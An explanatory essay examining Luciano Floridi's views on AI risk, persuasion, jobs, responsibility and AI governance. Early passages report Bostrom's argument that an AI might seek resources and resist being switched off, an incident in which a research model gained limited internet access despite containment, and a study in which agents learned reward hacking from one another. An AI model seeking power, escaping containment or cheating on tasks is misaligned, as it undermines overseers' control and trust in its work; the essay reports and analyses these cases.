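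Dung's five dimensions of agency, described above, help to explain how a system without a mind could cause this kind of trouble. He deliberately defines all five without requiring consciousness. In his minimal sense, a system has a goal if it keeps aiming for some state across many situations and despite disturbances, and if attributing the goal to it helps people predict what it will do. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means choosing something now because it makes something else possible later. Reinforcement learning can produce this sensitivity because it trains systems to maximize total reward rather than the reward at the next step.

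Bostrom argues that a capable planner might try to get money and computing power and to stay switched on whatever its goal was, because these are useful for almost any goal. It would not need to want power or know what power is. Dung calls his own suggestions about power-seeking speculative. He gave the chatbots of 2023 low scores on some dimensions because they waited for a prompt and could only produce text, though today's agents would score higher.

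OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The incident is evidence that a leading company's containment can fail, whether or not the contained system understands anything. But gaining internet access is not the same as seeking power, and OpenAI was able to stop its models.

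The other case is closer to Floridi's picture of AI. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Floridi could compare these agents with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016 after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler. He said Tay worked no better than a paper towel, soaking up whatever people sent it.

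Vaid's agents, however, picked up bad behavior from one another without a malicious user teaching them. This is hard to reconcile with Floridi's remark that the trouble is always human stupidity or evil. He can reply that people built the agents and set the tasks, which is a fair point about blame but doesn't help predict what the agents will do. Cheating on assigned tasks is still far from superintelligence, and neither case makes Good's explosion much more likely. But both are evidence against inferring that AI cannot get out of control because it has no mind.

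### Why Floridi also rejects AItheism

Floridi calls the opposite camp AItheists. He says they reason that AI is just computers, that computers only manipulate symbols according to rules, and that nothing of this kind can think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no genuine AI, and therefore no problem caused by it. Floridi accepts nearly all of this, but he rejects the inference that AI causes no problems. A machine can predict what people will buy, or change how they see themselves, without thinking.

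Floridi's main example of an AItheist is the American philosopher John Searle. In Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding a word. In 2014 Searle reviewed Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* in *The New York Review of Books*. Floridi says the review presented him as a believer in true AI and a metaphysician who thinks reality is intrinsically informational. He denied both and wrote a reply, which he says did not clear things up.

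The first charge was wrong. Floridi says Searle, like a BBC animation about the book's main idea, mistook being better at tasks for being better at thinking. The second charge is easier to understand, since Floridi does defend a view he calls informational realism. The two men hardly differ on machines. Floridi told Vilaça and Karasinski that his recorded discussion with Searle was not very interesting because they agreed.

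Floridi's official position is that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible, which puts him between the Singularitarians and the AItheists. He doesn't always keep to it. In the 2022 essay, he uses a happily married bachelor as an example of something logically impossible. In the 2024 interview, he says that "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms, like a happily married bachelor. Taken literally, that makes true AI impossible by definition, as AItheists believe, but he was probably only complaining about the name.

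### Does the fear distract from present harms?

Floridi once found Singularitarians funny, like people in tinfoil hats, but by 2015 he thought them irresponsible. He calls their fear a rich-world preoccupation. In his 2022 essay, he contrasts it with climate change, the pandemic and the 2.2 billion people who, according to UNICEF and the World Health Organization, lacked safely managed drinking water in 2019. The comparison is powerful, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified, and it would count equally against most work on AI ethics, including Floridi's.

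Researchers can test whether the fear distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

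That is good evidence against the simplest version of Floridi's claim, which assumes that people have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't settle whether talk of extinction takes money, research or political time away from other problems, since reading a few headlines is very different from setting a budget. Floridi's own experience gives his claim little support. He told ISSNAF that when he sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, bias, accountability and data governance took up the time. Superintelligence doesn't seem to have distracted the policymakers he worked with.

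### His position now, and his forecasting record

Floridi has become harsher about the motives of people who promote fears of superintelligence. In 2015 he liked to believe that Singularitarians acted from a sincere sense of urgency. By the 2024 interview he was calling the people who promote the fear hypocrites who stood to make money. He cited Elon Musk, who signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and then started an AI company. In the interview with Patricia Fernández de Lis that Instituto Humanitas Unisinos republished in December 2026, he describes the theory of an AI apocalypse as a sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. Greed may explain why some executives talk about the end of the world, but it can't explain Good's argument in 1965, because he had no AI to sell.

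Floridi told Italpress in *Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati e l’impatto ambientale* (2026) that there is a "good fear" of a tool as powerful as AI, which is about who controls what, about data and about the environment. The Argentine newspaper Perfil quoted him in September as saying that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to slow it.

In the same month he told ISSNAF that the enthusiasts and the prophets of doom are allies, because both assume that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing people. He had made the same point in a February 2020 column, and he declared a loud "I told you so". He added that predictions with dates can be checked.

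Floridi correctly predicted that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before July 16, 2018. In a Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had said many people in AI believed a computer would be close to passing the test within five years. Floridi offered to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if his prediction was wrong. In 2022 he wrote that programs were still failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s.

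That stopped being true soon afterward. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona, 73% of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time. In 2016 Floridi had said a machine passes if the judge can't tell the difference 70% of the time, a stricter standard than Turing's, and GPT-4.5 met even that. He always held that passing would not prove intelligence, so the result doesn't refute him. But he can no longer cite a lack of progress on the test as evidence that fears of superintelligence are scientifically unjustified.

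His economic forecasts are harder to judge. In *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), he warned that another period of cooler expectations and more careful investment would come. He gave no date, though he criticizes Singularitarians for the same omission, and an enormous boom came first. *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble* (2024) compares AI with the dot-com boom and four other bubbles. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, with an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). These revenues reflect real demand, but both companies are losing money, and Floridi may yet be right about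 the bubble. A crash would be little evidence about superintelligence either way, since the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Experienced forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also expected too little. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Company leaders, the people Floridi says to ask last, were only slightly too optimistic.

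## Which AI dangers does he take seriously, and how would he govern them?

Floridi told Italpress that the "good fear" of AI concerns control, data and the environment. Elsewhere he adds bias, persuasion and gaps in responsibility. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal essay that shares its main title with his 2023 book, Floridi (2024) distinguishes old problems that AI has made worse, old problems it has given a new form, and a few new ones it has created.

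Bias is an old problem. Floridi adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" to "bias in, bias out", because a system that learns from records of unfair decisions tends to repeat them. Privacy is also an old concern, but scale has changed it. In a 2023 interview with Cantarini, *Entrevista com Prof. Luciano Floridi*, he gave the example of shopkeepers in his grandmother's day, who kept a notebook of what each customer bought and owed. Companies now use the same legal justification, "legitimate interest", to track people automatically and sell them more, and he wants stricter limits on it.

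The clearest example of concentrated control is the pandemic's contact-tracing apps, which Floridi discussed in *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2020). Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly every smartphone, so they could decide which app designs would work well. Germany and Britain dropped their centralized designs and adopted the companies' system, which arguably protected privacy better. But the companies had overruled two elected governments.

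Floridi's environmental concerns include the electricity data centers use, the water and rare earths that go into hardware, and the combined effect as the number of systems grows. He still supports using AI, partly because it could help fight climate change. He and his colleagues call this a gambit, after the chess opening in which a player sacrifices a pawn for a better position. The gambit is worthwhile only if the gains exceed the losses, and his 2024 essay gives no figures for either.

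### Hypersuasion

Floridi counts persuasion among the new problems. In *Hypersuasion* (2024) he argues that AI outdoes earlier forms of persuasion because it is cheap and relentless and can tailor content to each person. He defines hypersuasion as AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to decide freely, by subtly guiding what they think, feel and do. The definition covers chatbots that argue and recommender systems that choose someone's news. He doesn't think hypersuasion is always bad, since the same methods could persuade people to do things that benefit them.

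*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI is unusually persuasive. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

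These results support Floridi's claim about AI's power but not his emphasis on tailoring. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

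Hypersuasion is supposed to be subtle and constant, unlike a single debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealthy chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

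This result counts against hypersuasion as Floridi defines it. AI persuades well when someone sits through a sustained argument, but a chatbot can't force anyone to do that. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found no evidence of it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. However, the stealth experiment covered only one policy and one kind of system, and it didn't test what happens when an algorithm decides which news people see.

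Floridi's worry about control may be better founded than his worry about subtlety. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign uses the same few models, the companies that build them can give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for.

His remedies for hypersuasion include privacy protection, fair competition, clear accountability and education. There is some evidence for education. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, in which a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade made them harder to persuade. Openness also helps if it is specific. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a label had little effect, but a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions reduced persuasion on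 all 60 issues.

### Jobs

Floridi expects AI to change the kind of work people do more than the amount. In September 2026 he told ISSNAF that warnings of a jobs apocalypse have "an abysmal record". His example is Amazon, which cut about 30,000 corporate jobs and at first put AI at the center of its explanation, but later said AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts. The cuts affected roughly 10% of Amazon's office staff but under 2% of its whole workforce, and Floridi remarks that the figure a writer chooses usually shows what they wanted to prove.

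Floridi thinks the present risk is a mismatch between the skills employers want and the skills workers have. He therefore argues that universities should teach fundamentals rather than the latest programming language or "prompt engineering". On the longer run, he follows the economist John Maynard Keynes, who expected machines to free people from much of their work. But he says unemployment becomes free time only if people keep their income and social standing, which makes unemployment a political question about taxes and distribution.

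One company's layoffs are little guide to a whole economy. The bad record of past warnings is also weak evidence, because past trends can end, as in Floridi's example of the turkeys that will never outgrow the planet. Retraining works only if machines don't learn the new tasks before the workers do, and his thesis that AI can take over tasks without understanding them doesn't ensure that. In his 2024 essay he sounded more worried, writing that AI was automating white-collar jobs and that policymakers should consider retraining and safety nets before the damage was done.

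### Who answers for what a machine does?

Floridi told ISSNAF that people can delegate a task but cannot delegate the responsibility for it. He stressed that he meant "cannot", not "may not". He thinks any attempt to pass responsibility to a machine will fail, because a machine without understanding can't answer for anything.

If Floridi is right about understanding, this shows that the machine isn't responsible, but not that anyone else is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a learning system can cause harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and that it would then be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

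Floridi tried to close the gap in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), which deals with the good or bad outcomes of many individually harmless acts. He proposes identifying the network of agents that produced an outcome and treating each of them, by default, as fully responsible for it, whatever they knew or intended. The agents then correct the outcome and repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable. One model is strict liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. Another is how engineers train neural networks, sending the error in the output back through the connections that produced it.

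Suppose a company uses software to pick 100 people to interview from 1,000 equally qualified applicants. Half the applicants are women, but the software picks 70 men and 30 women. The developer trained it in good faith on ten years of hiring records. The personnel department bought it because it had good reviews, a manager set the cutoff score, and a recruiter invited everyone above it. If responsibility requires fault, all four have an excuse. Under Floridi's rule, each is responsible for the whole imbalance. The developer has to retrain the software, the department has to demand test results for men and women, the manager has to review the cutoff, and the recruiter has to read some of the rejected applications. If the next list has 65 men and 35 women, they start again. The software is also part of the network, but they can only modify it or stop using it.

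The rule works well for preventing harm, since everyone involved has a reason to check what the others are doing, but less well for dividing damages. If the rejected women sue, making the recruiter pay as much as the developer would be harsh. Floridi aims to repair outcomes rather than punish people, so he can leave damages to the courts, but the courts will then have to ask who was at fault.

### Five principles from 47

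Floridi's procedure also needs a standard for what counts as an acceptable outcome, and he tries to supply one in his best-known work on AI ethics. In 2018 Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy, launched AI4People, a forum for EU institutions, civil society, companies and the media. Floridi chaired its scientific committee, which published *AI4People* (2018), an ethical framework with 20 recommendations. He and Josh Cowls presented its five principles separately in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019).

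Both papers compare six earlier documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, and statements by the engineering association IEEE, an ethics group advising the European Commission, a House of Lords committee and the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded. Together they contain 47 principles. Floridi and his co-authors found that most of these fit under the four principles of bioethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979, and added a fifth for what was left:

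- Beneficence: AI should promote well-being, preserve dignity and sustain the planet.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause harm, for example by invading privacy or being insecure.
- Autonomy: people should decide which decisions to hand over to machines, and be able to take them back.
- Justice: AI should spread its benefits fairly and not create new discrimination.
- Explicability: people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

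Explicability is needed because the other four principles are hard to apply to a system nobody can examine. A patient can ask a doctor why she recommends an operation, and can complain to a medical board if it goes wrong. If an algorithm rejects someone's loan application, the applicant may not know why, or even that an algorithm was involved, and so may be unable to tell whether the decision was unjust.

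Surprisingly, the papers list "capability caution" under the framework's principle of non-maleficence, next to privacy and security. The phrase comes from the Asilomar principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI when there is no consensus. Floridi and his co-authors also cite Asilomar's warnings about an arms race and about AI that recursively improves itself, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion.

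This seems to conflict with Floridi's view that, to the best of our knowledge, true AI will never arrive. He could say that the papers summarize what other people had written, and that caution about self-improving software doesn't require believing in a machine with a mind. Both points are fair, but the second is also the best reply to his dismissal of superintelligence. The papers leave open whether the principle should restrain AI developers (Frankenstein, as they put it) or the technology itself (his monster).

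### From principles to European law

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed Floridi and 51 others to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) kept four of the five principles, including explicability, dropped beneficence, and turned the remaining four into seven requirements, among them human oversight, data governance and accountability. Floridi remembers superintelligence as a minor topic, but the December 2018 draft included a short passage on long-term concerns such as self-improving general AI and noted that the group was divided over it.

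The guidelines were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding and sorts uses of AI by risk. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses like these and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

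Floridi and colleagues at Oxford and Bologna published capAI in 2022, when the Act was still a draft, to help companies follow its rules for high-risk systems. The procedure covers five stages of a system's life, from design to retirement, and produces three documents: an internal record of how the company checked for problems at each stage, a summary for the EU's public database, and an optional scorecard for customers and the public.

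CapAI grew out of Floridi's work with Jakob Mökander on ethics-based auditing, in which an auditor checks whether a system or organization behaves consistently with stated principles. An auditor can examine a system's code, its effects or the reasoning behind its decisions. In the hiring example, the code might contain nothing about sex, in which case only an audit of effects would show the 70 to 30 split. For large language models, Mökander, Floridi and others proposed separate audits of the company, the model before release and each product built on it, because the people who build a general-purpose model can't foresee all its uses.

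Floridi argues that regulation should not wait until innovators have finished. He told Cantarini that innovation is the accelerator and regulation the steering wheel, so good regulation determines a society's direction, not its speed. As a warning, he cites the Zeppelin, a successful business that filled its airships with flammable gas until people died. He thinks the world needs common rules for AI but strongly doubts that it will get them, pointing out that countries haven't agreed on a standard shape for electrical plugs.

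### Soft ethics and how to evade it

Even a good law leaves choices open. Floridi uses "hard ethics" for the moral reasoning that shapes or challenges laws, and "soft ethics" for deciding what to do beyond what the law requires. For example, a company might be legally free to sell software that guesses employees' moods and still have to decide whether it should. Soft ethics depends on the law already being decent, so people in a country with unjust laws need hard ethics first.

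Since nobody enforces soft ethics, organizations can fake it. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019) describes five ways to do so:

- Ethics shopping: picking principles that justify what one already does.
- Ethics bluewashing: making misleading claims or token gestures to look more ethical.
- Ethics lobbying: using promises of self-regulation to delay or weaken laws.
- Ethics dumping: moving unethical work to countries with weaker rules.
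- Ethics shirking: doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less return.

The five-principle framework is partly a response to ethics shopping, because a company finds it harder to choose convenient principles when everyone uses the same list.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) brings most of this work together. According to Syndicate, which hosted a symposium on the book, the first half argues that AI is agency without intelligence and the second discusses what to do about it. The second half covers the five principles, soft ethics, crime and the climate. It also warns against using too little AI out of "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns, or excessive reaction". Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar who also worked on AI4People, welcomes this warning in the symposium because a hospital that refuses a useful diagnostic tool can harm patients too. Alessandro Blasimme asks whether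 people are ends or merely means when societies reshape the world to suit AI.

### Are the principles too vague?

Brent Mittelstadt, a colleague of Floridi's at Oxford, made the best-known objection in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argues that the four principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping patients, belong to an old profession with its own norms, have proven ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licenses. AI developers have little of this, and two companies can both endorse "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it.

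Floridi largely accepts the diagnosis. In *From What to How* (2020), Jessica Morley, Floridi and two co-authors sorted the available tools for ethical AI by principle and by stage of development. They found that the tools clustered around a few combinations of principle and stage, especially explaining a finished model's decisions, and that many were hard to use. Floridi has tried to improve on these tools with auditing and capAI.

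Mökander and Floridi then followed an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca for a year. The main difficulties were agreeing on what to audit, applying the same standards across a decentralized company and measuring results, all of which are familiar from corporate governance. This supports Mittelstadt, because a better list of principles would have solved none of those problems. A company also can't learn from an audit how to weigh accuracy against privacy when it can't have both. Floridi told Cantarini that such compromises are unavoidable, though he rules out any compromise on torture. Because the five principles are unranked, most of those decisions are left to whoever applies them. The binding parts of the AI Act therefore matter more than the principles that helped to inspire it.

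### Do industry ties compromise the work?

Another objection is that Floridi has worked too closely with the companies he wants to govern. Companies took part in AI4People from the start, although the 2018 paper credits Atomium for its support. Francesca Rossi, one of the paper's 13 authors, worked for IBM. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group with Floridi, called the group's guidelines "ethics washing". He complained that industry representatives outnumbered ethicists and that the group had dropped his "red lines", the uses of AI he thought Europe should never allow.

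In March 2019, Google named Floridi to its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Thousands of Google employees objected to another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Floridi publicly called her appointment a grave error and said he had advised Google to remove her. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, little more than a week after announcing it.

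Floridi had no part in choosing the members, and the council never did any work that could have compromised him. His proposals also don't seem to favor industry, since AI4People recommended a new EU oversight agency and he has consistently defended binding law against calls to innovate first. But soft ethics leaves a lot to companies' judgment, which is risky for the reasons given in his own list of evasions. For example, appointing an advisory council that it can abolish in a week is a good way for a company to bluewash.
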